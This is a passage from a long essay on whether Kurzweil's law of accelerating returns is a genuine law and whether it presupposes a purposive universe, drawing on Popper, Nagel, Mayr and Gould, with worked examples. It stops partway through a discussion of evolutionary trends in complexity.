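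Kurzweil could better reply that someone who knows the causes of a trend can restate it as a conditional law. Rozov (1997), in *In memory of Sir Karl Raimund Popper*, accepts Popper's distinction as a rule for how not to write theoretical history, but defends "middle-range" laws, which hold only within a certain type of system. For example, light spreads differently through a crystal, a liquid and a gas, so when ice melts, the laws governing how light spreads there change. Historians can likewise look for laws that hold in one type of society, provided that they also explain how one type gives way to another. Rozov cites as a success the work of the sociologist Randall Collins, who explained long cycles of expansion and contraction among Chinese, European and Russian powers by the repeated action of a few simple laws.

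Computing fits Rozov's scheme rather well. Dennard's rule was a good guide to shrinking transistors but did not apply to relays or vacuum tubes. Kurzweil lacks the more general account of how each new method replaces the last.

He could still write accelerating returns as a conditional: if his assumptions about feedback, new methods and resources all hold, then capability grows exponentially. This is true, but it is close to arithmetic, like saying that savings at a fixed rate of interest double at regular intervals. The only doubt is whether the assumptions hold. Engineers can measure voltage and leakage before they build a chip to check whether Dennard's rule applies, but the only sure way to check whether a better method always arrives on time is to wait.

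### Laws outside physics

Popper's standard for laws may be too high. Few generalisations in biology or economics are universal and free of exceptions, but philosophers have proposed several ways that these and other "special sciences" (all sciences except fundamental physics) can still have laws.

The best-known way to keep a law that has exceptions is to add *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". When the price of bread rises, people buy less of it, other things being equal. If their incomes double in the same year, they may buy more, and economists still keep the law. But if the clause can excuse any exception, the law no longer rules anything out. In 1995 Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed that whoever invokes the clause must trace each exception to an interfering factor that also explains something else. Higher incomes, for instance, explain more than bread sales. A defender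 of accelerating returns would have to find such a factor to explain a lull. Saying that the next method has not arrived yet would not be enough, because that only describes the lull again.

David Lewis, developing an idea of John Stuart Mill and Frank Ramsey, considered all the deductive systems that could organise the facts of history, past and future. He defined laws as the regularities in the system with the best balance of simplicity and strength, where strength is the amount of information it contains. Other philosophers have since applied this "best-system" account to each science separately, in its own vocabulary. Accelerating returns is a weaker candidate for a law than it looks. Its one short formula seems to cover everything from the first cells to the microchip, but without a unit for order, it has few definite implications for, say, the Jurassic. A good fit to the past does not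 make something a law either, because the best system depends on the whole of history, including the future.

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), James Woodward is interested in whether a rule still holds when someone intervenes, more than in whether it is universal. For example, the stretch of a spring is proportional to the weight on it. If we hang a different weight, the rule still gives the right stretch, until the load is heavy enough to deform the spring. Woodward calls such a rule "invariant" under a range of interventions, and he considers it explanatory despite its exceptions. Moore's law does badly by this standard because it relates the number of components on a chip to the date, which nobody can intervene on and which does not itself cause the number to grow.

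Biologists have had a related dispute over whether evolution has any laws of its own. John Beatty argued in 1995 that every generalisation about living things belongs to one of two groups. Either it is really a piece of mathematics, physics or chemistry, or it is distinctively biological and describes an outcome of evolution, which could have gone differently and may yet change. According to Mendel's rule of segregation, the two copies of a gene have equal chances of reaching an offspring. The rule holds because of the way cell division evolved, and some genes in mice and fruit flies break it. Beatty concluded that there are no distinctively biological laws. (Biologists and others have nevertheless proposed several laws of evolution.)

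Sandra Mitchell replied that contingency comes in degrees. Even the regularities of physics may depend on conditions that arose early in the history of the universe, and Mendel's rule, despite its exceptions, is stable enough for breeders to rely on. She would ask how stable a generalisation is, and under what conditions, instead of sorting everything into laws and accidents. Moore's law is clearly contingent by Beatty's argument, since it needed silicon, rich customers and fierce competition, but by Mitchell's it was still a regularity stable enough for companies to plan factories around for decades.

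None of these accounts rules out quantitative laws of society. West, in *Can there be a Quantitative Theory for the History of Life & Society?*, points out that human groups face the same basic constraints of energy and information as other living things, whatever people intend. He suggests looking for laws in "coarse-grained" variables, which leave out most of the detail. This is a sensible hope, and cost per calculation is one such variable, but someone still has to find the law and test it.

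### Four questions

Mitchell's approach lets us compare very different generalisations without first settling what a law is. For each one we can ask what it covers, what exceptions it has, whether it supports counterfactuals (claims about cases that never occurred), and whether anyone knows the mechanism. The four examples below include the second law of thermodynamics and Wright's law. Under the second law, entropy, roughly a measure of disorder, does not fall in an isolated system. Under Wright's law, unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles.

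| | Scope | Exceptions | Counterfactuals | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second law of thermodynamics | Isolated systems of many particles | Tiny, brief fluctuations, which theory predicts | Yes | Known |
| Wright's law | Many manufactured products, each with its own rate | Some, such as nuclear power plants in several countries | Some | Partly known |
| Moore's law | One industry, over several decades | A slower rate from 1975, and later delays | Very few | Partly known |
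| Accelerating returns | All evolutionary processes; in 2024, mainly information technologies | Hard to identify | Claimed but untested | Feedback, which does not fix the rate |

The second law is strong because it rests on counting possible arrangements. If 100 gas molecules move freely in a box, the chance of finding them all in the left half at a given moment is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. With five molecules it is 1 in 32. Physicists can therefore explain why the law almost never fails for a roomful of air and why they see small violations in very small systems. They can also predict what would happen in an engine that nobody has built. But the law gives only the direction of change, and calculating how fast a cup of coffee cools takes other physics. Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns gives both a direction and a rate, so in that respect it is a stronger claim than the second law,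 though it has far less evidence behind it.

Wright's law and Moore's law differ most clearly in what they predict for cases that have not occurred. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative production cuts a product's cost by 20 per cent, and that cumulative production doubles every two years. The cost then falls by 20 per cent every two years, so a rule based on production and a rule based on the calendar, which is the form of Moore's law, fit the past record equally well. If every factory then closed for ten years, Wright's law predicts that the cost would stay the same, while the calendar rule predicts that it would fall by 67 per cent. Such a fall without any production seems implausible. But Wright's law does better here only if production causes the savings, and some of the influence may run the other way, since cheaper products sell in larger numbers.

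Accelerating returns has the widest scope in the table and is the hardest to prove wrong. If a method levels off, a defender can call that the top of an S-curve, and if progress then pauses, he can say the next S-curve may be about to begin. Farnam Street raises a similar worry about a supposed law of increasing technological complexity, which is that believers tend to interpret all new evidence in its light until nothing could count against it. Kurzweil does better when he makes numerical forecasts for specific dates. His forecast of what $1,000 of computing will do in 2049 can fail, but if it failed by twenty years, he could keep the law and change the constants.

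A formula that fits past events very well may not hold in the future. In *The Singularity in Big History*, Korotayev and LePoire describe a very simple formula that closely matches a series of events from the formation of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA, with a singularity in about 2029. They see no reason to expect unprecedented acceleration then, and think it more reasonable to treat the date as a turning point after which the pace of change will slow down.

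### The charge of historicism

Graeme Snooks, an economic historian at the Australian National University, has applied Popper's term "historicism" to Kurzweil. In a 2020 chapter, he asks whether the Singularity is a scientific concept or a metaphysical construct of historicism. Fisher and Severini summarise his charge as "unscientific historicism", meaning that Kurzweil and others draw conclusions their models are too weak to support.

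Twenty years earlier, Snooks (2000), in *Uncovering the Laws of Global History*, had divided historicists into two groups. "Metaphysical" historicists, such as Hegel and Marx, saw history as movement toward or away from an ideal form of society. "Positive" historicists, such as Auguste Comte and Mill, extended historical patterns, such as the growth of population or wealth, into the future as if they were laws. For Snooks, a real law must not be tied to a particular time or place, must be supported by evidence both directly and through other laws, and must support counterfactuals. Kurzweil's law, as he words it, is not tied to a particular time or place, but it has little of the support that Snooks demands.

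Unlike Popper, Snooks believes that history has laws. He lists them and argues that civilisation could never have started without them. This does not follow, because a process can obey the laws of chemistry and heredity at every step without any law governing its overall course, as Popper pointed out. According to Harper (2020), in *Fresh Look at the Global History*, Snooks finds that the true large-scale trend of history is exponential, while other contributors to the volume favour a hyperbola. His quarrel with Kurzweil, who also sees an exponential, is therefore less about the shape of the past than about the model meant to explain it.

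The charge that Kurzweil treats a trend as a law is about half right. He offers a mechanism as well as an extrapolation, but when he predicts when new methods will arrive, he relies on the past record and so treats a trend as a law in the way Popper described. Danaylov (2026), in *NOT Logic, BIOLogic*, compares him with Marx, who was sure that nobody could stop the revolution. The comparison fits Kurzweil's certainty better than his individual forecasts, some of which can be tested in ordinary ways.

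A forecast can also be right without a law behind it. The blogger Perone, who sees historicism returning in discussions of AI, objects to people treating their predictions as scientific but doesn't dispute the predictions. Computing may well keep getting cheaper for decades. On present evidence, accelerating returns and Moore's law are both trends with partial explanations, and the long-range version of accelerating returns depends on conditions that nobody has shown will last. Gordon Moore found his trend by counting components, which doesn't require the universe to have a purpose.

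## Whether the argument needs a purposive universe

Kurzweil predicts more than Moore did, since he expects a new computing method to take over every time an old one reaches its limits. Physics gives no obvious reason to expect this. It would be less surprising if the universe were heading toward greater order and intelligence, so that whatever the next step required tended to become available. Several critics think Kurzweil believes something like this. Whether he needs to believe it depends on what a purposive universe would be and which of his claims would fail without one.

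### Five kinds of teleology

In *Changing ideologies*, a 1997 interview, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr complained that a new book on teleology came out almost every year and was always "a complete mess", because philosophers used one word for five different things. A *teleomatic* process reaches an end state through physical law alone, as when a red-hot iron cools to room temperature. A *teleonomic* process has a goal encoded in an organism's genetic programme. Adapted features, such as the heart and the eye, serve a function but do not move toward anything. Purposive behaviour involves planning, as when a pride of lions splits up to surround its prey. Cosmic teleology would be an intrinsic drive toward perfection in nature as a whole, which in Mayr's view "simply doesn't exist".

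Mayr used the idea of a genetic programme to explain how a goal can guide a process without the future acting on the past. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, gives the example of a salmon returning to the stream where it hatched. The instructions are in place before the salmon sets out, and they exist because earlier salmon that found their way home left more offspring. Okasha finds the notion of a genetic programme questionable, but the point about timing still holds, since whatever steers the salmon is already inside it. He also stresses that under Darwinism evolution itself has no goals, although the organisms it produces do.

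Mayr's verdict on cosmic teleology is hard to check without knowing what would count as evidence for teleology. The philosopher Thomas Nagel describes what would in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012). Nagel thinks physics alone cannot explain consciousness, and that a good theory should make conscious life something to expect instead of a fluke. He also doesn't believe in God, so he proposes a new type of natural law with two requirements. First, physics must leave several next states open, each with its own probability. Second, the states that lead to a certain outcome, such as life, must be significantly more likely than physics alone makes them, simply because they lead to it.

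Nagel gives no formula, but a simple one would be

P\*(s) = P(s)·h(s)/Z

where P(s) is the probability that physics assigns to the next state s, h(s) measures how far s advances the outcome, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a molecule can fold in two ways, that physics makes them equally likely, and that only one of them leads toward a living cell. If h is 3 for that fold and 2 for the other, the probabilities become 60 and 40 per cent.

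Such a law would make life more likely but not certain. If life needed ten favourable folds in a row, the law would raise the chance from about 0.1 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

The philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan asked in 2006 what teleological causation would be like for a stone that seeks the centre of the Earth, as Aristotle thought stones did. In their model, as *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* (Kodaj, 2023) describes it, the stone always takes whichever available path moves it toward its goal fastest over the next stretch of time. If the stone is dropped above a bucket hanging in a well, it falls into the bucket, although a detour around the bucket would have taken it closer to the centre in the end. The model therefore requires only that the stone be disposed to take certain paths, not that it have a mind or receive a signal from the future.

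Kodaj finds the model too narrow, because many things with goals do not take the fastest path. A king may delay a campaign to win a more decisive victory, and a foetus does not become a baby as fast as possible. He bases his own definition on a rat in a maze. The rat's behaviour is *plastic*, because it reaches the food from many starting points, and *persistent*, because it finds another way when someone blocks a passage. A marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from any point on the rim, but it gets stuck behind the first barrier. Kodaj calls the kind of teleology that modern science supposedly abolished "spooky", and for this kind he also requires that the disposition to behave in these ways not reduce to the properties of the system's parts or of other things.

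### Direction without purpose

The second law of thermodynamics gives nature a direction, but that does not imply an aim. Suppose a smith takes a large iron bar at 900 kelvin (about 630 °C) out of the fire, into a room at 300 kelvin. When 900 joules of heat pass from the bar to the room, the bar loses 900/900 = 1 joule per kelvin of entropy and the room gains 900/300 = 3, so the total rises by 2. If the same heat passed from the room to the bar, the total would fall by 2, which the law rules out. The two temperatures determine which way the heat flows, so the bar cools even though the smith needs it hot.

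The principle of least action looks more purposive, because its formula contains the end of the process. For a ball of mass m at height x moving with speed v, the action over a flight of T seconds is

S = ∫₀ᵀ (½mv² − mgx) dt

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Take a ball of one kilogram that someone throws straight up and catches at the same height two seconds later, and let g be 10 metres per second squared. The curves x = h·t·(2 − t) all start and finish at the hand and peak at h metres. Their action is (4/3)(h² − 10h), which comes to −32 for a peak of 4 metres, −33.3 for 5 metres and −32 for 6 metres. The real ball rises to 5 metres, where the action is lowest.

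This calculation uses the end of the flight to work out the middle, but the end point does not pull on the ball. It is only something the physicist knows about the throw. The same mathematics turns the principle into Newton's law, on which the ball accelerates downward at g whatever happens later. If a friend on a ladder catches the ball at the top, its first second of flight is the same. Pierre-Louis Maupertuis, who announced a version of the principle in the 1740s, took nature's apparent efficiency as evidence of God. But nature is not always efficient in this way, since light reflecting from some curved mirrors takes a slower path than the ones next to it.

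### A test for purpose

These cases suggest testing a law by changing only what a step will later lead to, while keeping every cause that can act on the step the same. The law is purposive if its forecast changes because the outcome is no longer good or needed, and it depends only on prior causes if the forecast stays the same.

Nagel's molecule shows how the test works. Suppose a nearby star has exploded and its radiation will sterilise the molecule's planet in twenty years. Nothing from the explosion can have reached the molecule yet, so under any ordinary law it folds as it would have without the explosion. Under Nagel's law, the favoured fold no longer leads to life, so the odds should return to fifty–fifty. A 60 to 40 ratio of folds would not by itself prove Nagel's law, because ordinary chemistry can also favour one shape.

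"Good or needed" is a little too narrow to describe ends in general. Kodaj points out that history could be heading toward catastrophe, and that a man may set out to count the blades of grass in his garden for no reason. Strictly, then, the forecast must depend on the outcome being an end, whether good or bad. The simpler wording is adequate for Kurzweil because he thinks people want or need the outcomes he predicts.

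Human plans count as prior causes. A woman walks to a shop that closed an hour ago because she believes it is open. Similarly, engineers' wish for a faster chip can explain why they work on it, whether or not they succeed.

### One curve for several purposes

Kurzweil measures order by fit to a purpose, so his concept of order has purpose built into it. He writes that the key to any evolutionary process is "defining the problem". In a program that evolves stock market strategies, the programmer defines the problem as making money. For living things, Kurzweil names survival as the problem, but nobody set it. Some organisms leave descendants and others do not, and the descendants inherit the traits that helped their ancestors reproduce.

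Biologists often talk as if organisms had survival and reproduction in mind. Okasha cites the explanation that female rats kill malformed young because they don't want to waste resources on them. Such talk doesn't require a purpose beyond the animals, whether it is a useful shorthand or a human prejudice. Kurzweil's definition doesn't require a purposive universe either. An organism fits its surroundings because of which ancestors survived, and a chip is cheap because of what engineers designed and customers bought.

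The difficulty begins when Kurzweil (2005) puts evolution and technology on one curve. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he charts milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer, and writes that order and complexity are growing exponentially in such charts. But the axes show how long ago each event happened and how long it took for the next one to follow, not order or complexity. If order means fitness for survival, it is far from clear that it has grown exponentially, since bacteria have lasted more than three billion years and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000. If order means calculations per dollar, it can't be measured for bacteria.

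A common scale for evolution and technology would require a common purpose that survival and cheap computing both partly fulfil. Functional information, which measures in bits how rare the configurations that perform a function are, supplies a common unit, but someone still has to choose the function. No organism or company has such a common purpose. A universe that aimed at intelligence would have one, and a single curve of increasing order would then make sense. Without that purpose, Kurzweil can draw one curve for computing and several for life, each with its own measure, but he would have to give up the claim that the chip industry continues a trend nearly four billion years old.

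### When the old method runs out

The computing industry's past changes of method do not look purposive. In *The Intelligent Universe*, a talk for the website Edge, Kurzweil (2002) says that when vacuum tubes could shrink no further, the transistor was "already waiting in the wings". Bell Labs had built the first transistor in 1947 because it wanted a better amplifier and switch for the telephone network. Makers of hearing aids and radios then bought transistors for their own reasons. The transistor would still have existed even if engineers could have gone on shrinking vacuum tubes for another fifty years.

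Need alone doesn't support the forecast that this will happen every time. The end of a method creates a need, which is a real cause because it moves money and researchers. But they can only increase the search, not change what there is to find. Alchemists with rich patrons tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, and no chemical reaction does it. Airline passengers would like to arrive sooner, yet today's airliners cruise at about the speed of the Boeing 707 of 1958, and the supersonic Concorde left service in 2003 without a successor.

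Anyone who says that the search will always succeed must therefore assume that nature contains a suitable and affordable method wherever people need one. Under the test, this assumption is purposive if need is the only reason for it. Kurzweil comes close to stating it in the prologue to his 2005 book. As a boy he read the *Tom Swift Jr.* novels, in which the young inventor always thinks of an idea that saves the day. Kurzweil writes that he remains convinced that, whatever the difficulty, "there is an idea that can enable us to prevail", and that people can find it. This is a good attitude for an inventor, who will certainly fail if he stops looking. As a claim about nature it needs a reason, and a history of successful inventions is a biased sample because it leaves out the problems nobody solved.

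Kurzweil also has better evidence. In the 2002 talk, he points to research already under way on three-dimensional molecular computing, which only a few years earlier many computer scientists had doubted was feasible. Working prototypes and published results are prior causes, and they would be grounds for a forecast even if nobody needed the product. They can support a forecast of the next change of method, but they don't support forecasts of the changes after it.

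### Asteroids

In his 2004 statement for Edge, Kurzweil claims that large asteroid impacts increase chaos temporarily but "end up increasing—deepening—the order" that evolution creates. The obvious example is the asteroid, some ten kilometres wide, that struck 66 million years ago and wiped out the dinosaurs, apart from the birds. Mammals later spread into the places the dinosaurs had left. The claim is defensible for this case, and ordinary biology explains what happened.

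The rule that impacts deepen order could hold without exception only if something limited the size of the asteroids that hit the Earth. Vesta, one of the largest bodies in the asteroid belt, is about 525 kilometres across, and an object that big would hit with enough energy to boil away the oceans. Collisions and gravity determine which rocks reach us, and neither depends on how much damage life can turn to advantage. Without such a limit, the rule only describes the impacts so far, and we can describe those only because our ancestors survived them.

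Kurzweil doesn't seem to rely on the rule himself. In *The Intelligent Universe*, he expects that when the next big asteroid comes, people will send up a probe and "blast it out of the sky", and he counts this as a victory of intelligence over the unintelligent forces of nature.

### The universe wakes up

Kurzweil's language is most purposive when he describes the last of his six epochs, in which intelligence spreads through all matter. He titles this epoch "The Universe Wakes Up" and calls it "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe".

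The mechanism behind the image is less mystical. In the 2002 talk, Kurzweil estimates that people and their machines will use up the solar system's computing potential in the twenty-second century and will then want "ever-greater horizons". He multiplies present computing capacity by 1,000 every decade for thirty decades, which gives a factor of 10⁹⁰. This is about the number of bits that the physicist Seth Lloyd estimated for the whole universe. Light crosses only a small part of our galaxy in 300 years, so filling the universe in that time would require travelling faster than light. Kurzweil labels this step a conjecture.

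However fanciful the numbers, the expansion happens because intelligent beings want to expand. This is purposive behaviour in Mayr's sense, on a very large scale, and by the test it is an ordinary cause. Kurzweil says that these beings will be able to decide whether to continue. If they can decide against it, "destiny" is the wrong word for the waking of the universe, because predicting it means forecasting their preferences and abilities.

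The beginning of Kurzweil's story also sounds purposive. He opens the talk by claiming that the universe was "set up in an exquisitely specific way", which allowed people to evolve and to reason about it. Physicists do find that modest changes to some physical constants would have ruled out stars or complex chemistry. But Kurzweil closes the talk with the anthropic principle, that observers can only find themselves in a universe that allows observers. He invokes it again in 2005, when he contrasts those who see "a divine hand" in the constants with those who prefer that principle. He also mentions theories of many universes with different laws, and admits that it is hard to imagine testing them. He does not choose the divine hand. Choosing it would not help his forecast much, because constants that permit life do not ensure it, as Mars has the same constants as Earth but no known life.

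### Acorns and oaks

Bess nevertheless reads Kurzweil as treating the universe like an acorn that grows into an oak, fulfilling an inner purpose through many stages. Bess finds the same "cosmic purposiveness" in the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who held that history ends with the divine Spirit returning to itself, and in Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist.

Teilhard is the best comparison because he was openly teleological. He thought that matter evolves toward greater complexity and consciousness, and that human minds are joining into a single thinking layer around the planet and converging on what he called the Omega Point, which he identified with God. He believed the Omega Point already exists and draws evolution toward itself. Without that attraction, his theory cannot explain why the convergence should succeed. Kurzweil describes a similar end, but he relies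 on other causes, namely feedback, competition and money, which would still operate if he removed every mention of destiny.

An acorn can grow into an oak because it inherits a genetic programme from a long line of oaks that reproduced. A purposive universe would need a similar programme, and nobody has found one. Even with this programme, most acorns never become oaks, because squirrels eat them or they land in the shade.

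Bess objects that a story about the goal of all history can be neither verified nor falsified, because checking it would require a view from outside history. This objection is too broad, because if a law like Nagel's existed, chemists inside the universe could in principle detect it by counting how often molecules fold the helpful way. The objection does apply to a purpose that doesn't affect any particular event, and Kurzweil's "destiny" may well be of that kind.

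Bess also complains that Kurzweil lacks a sense of the tragic. He finds confident predictions of a glorious collective future rather silly after Auschwitz, Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which nearly ended in nuclear war. He concludes that humans probably have no fixed destiny, only hard choices. This is a strong argument against any guarantee of such a future, because a single war could have ended the computing trend however well it was going. Kurzweil partly agrees. In 2005 he writes that the Singularity will also amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations, so "its full story has not yet been written". If he means this literally, he doesn't think a happy ending is destined either.

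Fisher and Severini state the charge of teleology most quotably, but one piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They cite the first page of Kurzweil's opening chapter for the claim that the spread of order is the "meaning" and "purpose" of technological change. On that page, Kurzweil writes only that he has sought to understand the meaning and purpose of the upheaval he has witnessed. The passages about destiny are better evidence for the charge.

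They also report that many critics accuse Kurzweil of leaving science for a form of religious argument. They cite, among others, the philosopher John Gray; the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn, who traces resemblances and a possible historical link to Teilhard; and Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, who wrote a chapter called "Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic", meaning that it rests on faith. When a documentary maker asked Kurzweil whether God exists, he answered, "Not yet." The resemblance to religion is real, but it doesn't settle whether computers will keep getting cheaper, because a forecast held for religious reasons can still be correct.

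Fisher and Severini's remarks on Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, are more useful. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Suleyman distances himself from the Singularity movement and explains technological growth by demand, costs and incentives, none of which involves a cosmic purpose. Yet he treats the growth as inevitable. Fisher and Severini think he has merely moved the purpose from the cosmos to "technology", which becomes a "Promethean monolith" living out its own fate. An author can therefore say nothing about the universe and still assume that growth is guaranteed, even though demand, costs and incentives do not guarantee it.

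### Those who accept natural purposes

Some philosophers and biologists think that science gave up teleology too quickly. Tugby argues in *Teleology* (2024) that many things in nature are directed toward ends because of the powers they have. He denies that this involves backward causation. A knife's function is to cut even if it never cuts anything, so the function must lie in what the knife can do now, not in a future event. Babcock and McShea say in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma* (2023) that their account of goal-directedness is compatible with physical determinism. Kodaj thinks that even the spooky kind of teleology could be real if organisms, minds or societies have goal-seeking dispositions that do not reduce to their parts.

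These views are more respectable than Mayr's dismissal of philosophers suggests, but they give Kurzweil little support. Most concern the goals of particular systems, such as organisms, and do not imply that history as a whole has a goal. Even a universe with a real goal might never reach it, because real goals can go unfulfilled. Hawthorne and Nolan used this fact to argue against the idea that future ends cause the steps toward them. If a foetus dies in an accident, the healthy baby never exists and so cannot have caused anything, yet the development had a direction.

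Nagel goes further than the others by proposing that the goal changes what matter does. In *Mind and Cosmos*, a blog post named after Nagel's book, the physicist Sean Carroll (2013) objects that this would require particles to disobey the known laws of physics. Billions of years ago the Earth had no conscious creatures, only atoms bumping into one another. If physics alone would never have produced consciousness, at some point the atoms must have departed from their expected paths. Carroll asks when this happened, whether energy and momentum were conserved, and how the equations for the electron should change.

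Nagel could answer that physics is not deterministic and that his laws influence which of the possible outcomes occurs. But they would still violate quantum theory if they made an outcome likelier than the theory allows, and experiments have confirmed the theory's probabilities with great precision. Such a bias could be too small or too rare for anyone to have noticed, but Nagel admits that he has no theory that gives its size.

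One reader of the post suggested that consciousness might need an extra law that does not change how particles behave. Carroll replied that such a law would have no effect on anything, including what people say and write about consciousness. He credits Nagel with seeing that if consciousness lies outside physics, a radical change such as teleology may follow. But Carroll finds teleology implausible, and takes this as a reason to think that consciousness is physical. The strength of this argument depends on how sure one is of each premise, and philosophers of mind are less sure than Carroll that physics can explain consciousness. For claims about molecules and microchips, however, the burden of proof is on those who want to alter well-tested laws.

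The objection doesn't apply directly to Kurzweil, because he proposes no such alteration. In the 2002 talk, he says that intelligence will overrule physical forces by manipulating natural laws, without repealing them. So he cannot appeal to a bias in nature when the ordinary causes he cites are not enough.

### Without the cosmic language

The best defence of Kurzweil is to accept what he says about physics and drop the rest. People want faster and cheaper computers, and companies earn money by supplying them. Kurzweil writes that innovators seek to improve things by multiples. These goals are enough to explain why the technology moves in one direction and not at random, just as the lions' plan explains why they converge on the zebra. The account doesn't require the outcome to be good for the universe, and replacing "destiny" with "forecast" and "wakes up" with "fills with computers" would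 leave its equations unchanged.

On this reading, the argument for continued progress does not need a purposive universe, so refuting cosmic teleology does not refute it. But without that purpose, progress is not guaranteed. Engineers may fail to find the next method, just as the lions sometimes go hungry however well they plan. Goals can also change. Customers may decide that their computers are fast enough, or governments may restrict what companies can build.

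A guarantee would not have required a purpose. A law like gravity would be enough if someone could show that ordinary causes make every successor method arrive on time, but nobody has shown this. A purpose of Nagel's kind would not have been enough, since it only improves the odds of more intelligence and would have to make it certain.

Without either, the record supports a probability. Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough idea of how large it might be. If every possible success rate is equally likely beforehand, then after n successes in n attempts the chance that the next m attempts all succeed is

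(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Laplace's rule of succession gives a 5/6 chance, or about 83 per cent, that the next change of method in computing will succeed, given the four past successes that Kurzweil counts. It gives a 1/2 chance that the next five will all succeed. The rule uses only this record and ignores what engineers know about particular materials and budgets, so better information could raise or lower both figures.

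Such odds are still useful. Kurzweil began studying technology trends as an inventor in the 1970s because he saw that most inventions fail because they arrive before the parts or customers they depend on. An inventor can choose a project based on an 83 per cent chance that computing will keep improving, and plan for the possibility that it won't.

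## How evolution can have a direction without a purpose

Kurzweil traces his curve back to the first cells, and life seems to have moved in one direction since then. Three billion years ago all organisms were microbes, and now there are also oaks, whales and people. The belief that evolution increases complexity runs from Jean-Baptiste Lamarck and Herbert Spencer to the late twentieth century, as *Evolution, Complexity, and Life History Theory* describes. It was so familiar that the biologist Daniel McShea called his 1991 paper questioning it "Complexity and Evolution: What Everybody Knows", a title discussed in Discover's *Onward and Upward?* Biologists have since described several ways in which complexity could rise without anything steering it upward. If one of them also made the rise exponential, it would account for the biological half of Kurzweil's law.

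### A random walk beside a wall

In his book *Full House* (1996), the Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould explained the rise in complexity by comparing evolution to a drunk man leaving a bar. The man staggers along a pavement between the wall of the bar and the gutter. He is as likely to lurch toward one as the other, but he can't pass through the wall, so he eventually falls into the gutter. Gould argued that life began beside a similar wall, because nothing much simpler than a bacterium can live on its own. Lineages that changed at random therefore had room to spread only toward greater complexity.

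A small model illustrates the effect. Complexity comes in levels, with the simplest possible organism at level 1, and every lineage splits in two at each step. One branch moves up a level and the other moves down, or stays at level 1 if the lineage is already there.

| Step | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
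| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.19 |

Away from the wall, steps up and down are equally common. Yet the maximum rises by one level with each step, and the mean more than doubles in four steps. Level 1 is still the most crowded. Gould made the same point about bacteria, which were the most common organisms three billion years ago and still are.

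The mean rises more slowly over time because, as the lineages spread out, a smaller share of them is close enough to the wall to be affected by it. The mean grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps. It is about 8.5 after 100 steps and about 16.5 after 400, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

McShea calls this a passive trend, meaning that undirected change spreads away from a lower limit. In a driven trend, lineages change more often in one direction than in the other. Miconi (2008), in *Evolution and Complexity*, argues that evolution has an "arrow of complexity" and that a passive trend is the most reasonable explanation for it. The model could also apply to tools, but *Complexity and technological evolution* finds the evidence for an overall rise in technological complexity scarce and inconclusive. A few spectacular cases, such as the Apollo missions, may give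 the impression of a universal rise.

Chance may even favour simple forms. *Mapping life's disparity and evolutionary constraints in a geometric complexity space*, published in 2026, discusses a general bias toward simplicity and notes that this bias seems to contradict the rise in maximum complexity. The bias may arise because more genetic sequences produce a simple, repetitive form than an elaborate one, so random mutations produce the simple form more often.

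Maximum complexity can rise as life diversifies even if most changes are toward simplicity. If each lineage in the model has a 60 per cent chance of moving down a level and a 40 per cent chance of moving up, the lineages settle into a stable pattern in which the share at least k levels above the wall is (2/3)^k. The most complex of 1,000 lineages should then be about 17 levels up, and the most complex of a million about 34. But raising the maximum by one level requires 50 per cent more lineages.

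### Telling the two kinds of trend apart

In 1994 McShea proposed three tests to distinguish driven trends from passive ones. The simplest tracks the minimum complexity among lineages, which should rise in a driven trend and stay near the lower limit in a passive one. The test is not decisive, because a few simple lineages can persist even in a driven trend.

A better test compares ancestors with their descendants and counts increases and decreases. Researchers have to leave out lineages near the lower limit, where increases outnumber decreases even in a passive trend. They also need to know which species descended from which, and fossils seldom show that directly.

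McShea's third test uses a subgroup that began far from the wall. In the unbiased model, a group that starts at level 20 has 16 lineages after four steps, at levels 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 in the proportions 1:4:6:4:1. This distribution is symmetrical, whereas life as a whole has a long tail toward high complexity. If that tail came from something that acts on every lineage, the subgroup should have a long tail too.

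The largest study of this kind concerns body size, which is easier to measure than complexity. In *Cope's rule in the evolution of marine animals* (2015), Noel Heim and colleagues compiled the sizes of 17,208 genera from the past 542 million years. Average volume rose by a factor of 150, which makes an animal of the same shape about five times as long. The maximum rose by a factor of more than 100,000, while the minimum fell by less than a factor of 10.

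Heim and colleagues found that random drift from a small starting size could not produce the pattern, although the minimum suggests a passive trend. Most of the increase happened because classes of larger animals branched into more genera than classes of smaller ones. *Divergent vertebral formulae shape the evolution of axial complexity in mammals* (Li, Brinkworth and colleagues, 2023) calls this process clade sorting and lists it alongside passive and driven trends. Clade sorting can raise the average size even if no individual lineage tends to grow.

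Biologists have often studied complexity in the backbone, because it repeats one kind of part many times and they can measure how much the copies differ. Using this measure, McShea compared ancestral and descendant mammals and found no consistent increase in complexity, which suggests a random walk. But mammals already have unusually varied vertebrae, so an increase could have happened before mammals evolved.

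Jones, Angielczyk and Pierce (2019), in *Stepwise shifts underlie evolutionary trends in morphological complexity*, looked for it in 15 well-preserved fossil synapsids, from the wider group that gave rise to mammals, and in 35 living mammals. They compared seven models of how complexity, X, changes over time. The models combine three basic kinds of change:

- random walk: dX = σ·dB
- steady upward trend: dX = μ·dt + σ·dB
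- pull toward an optimum: dX = α·(θ − X)·dt + σ·dB

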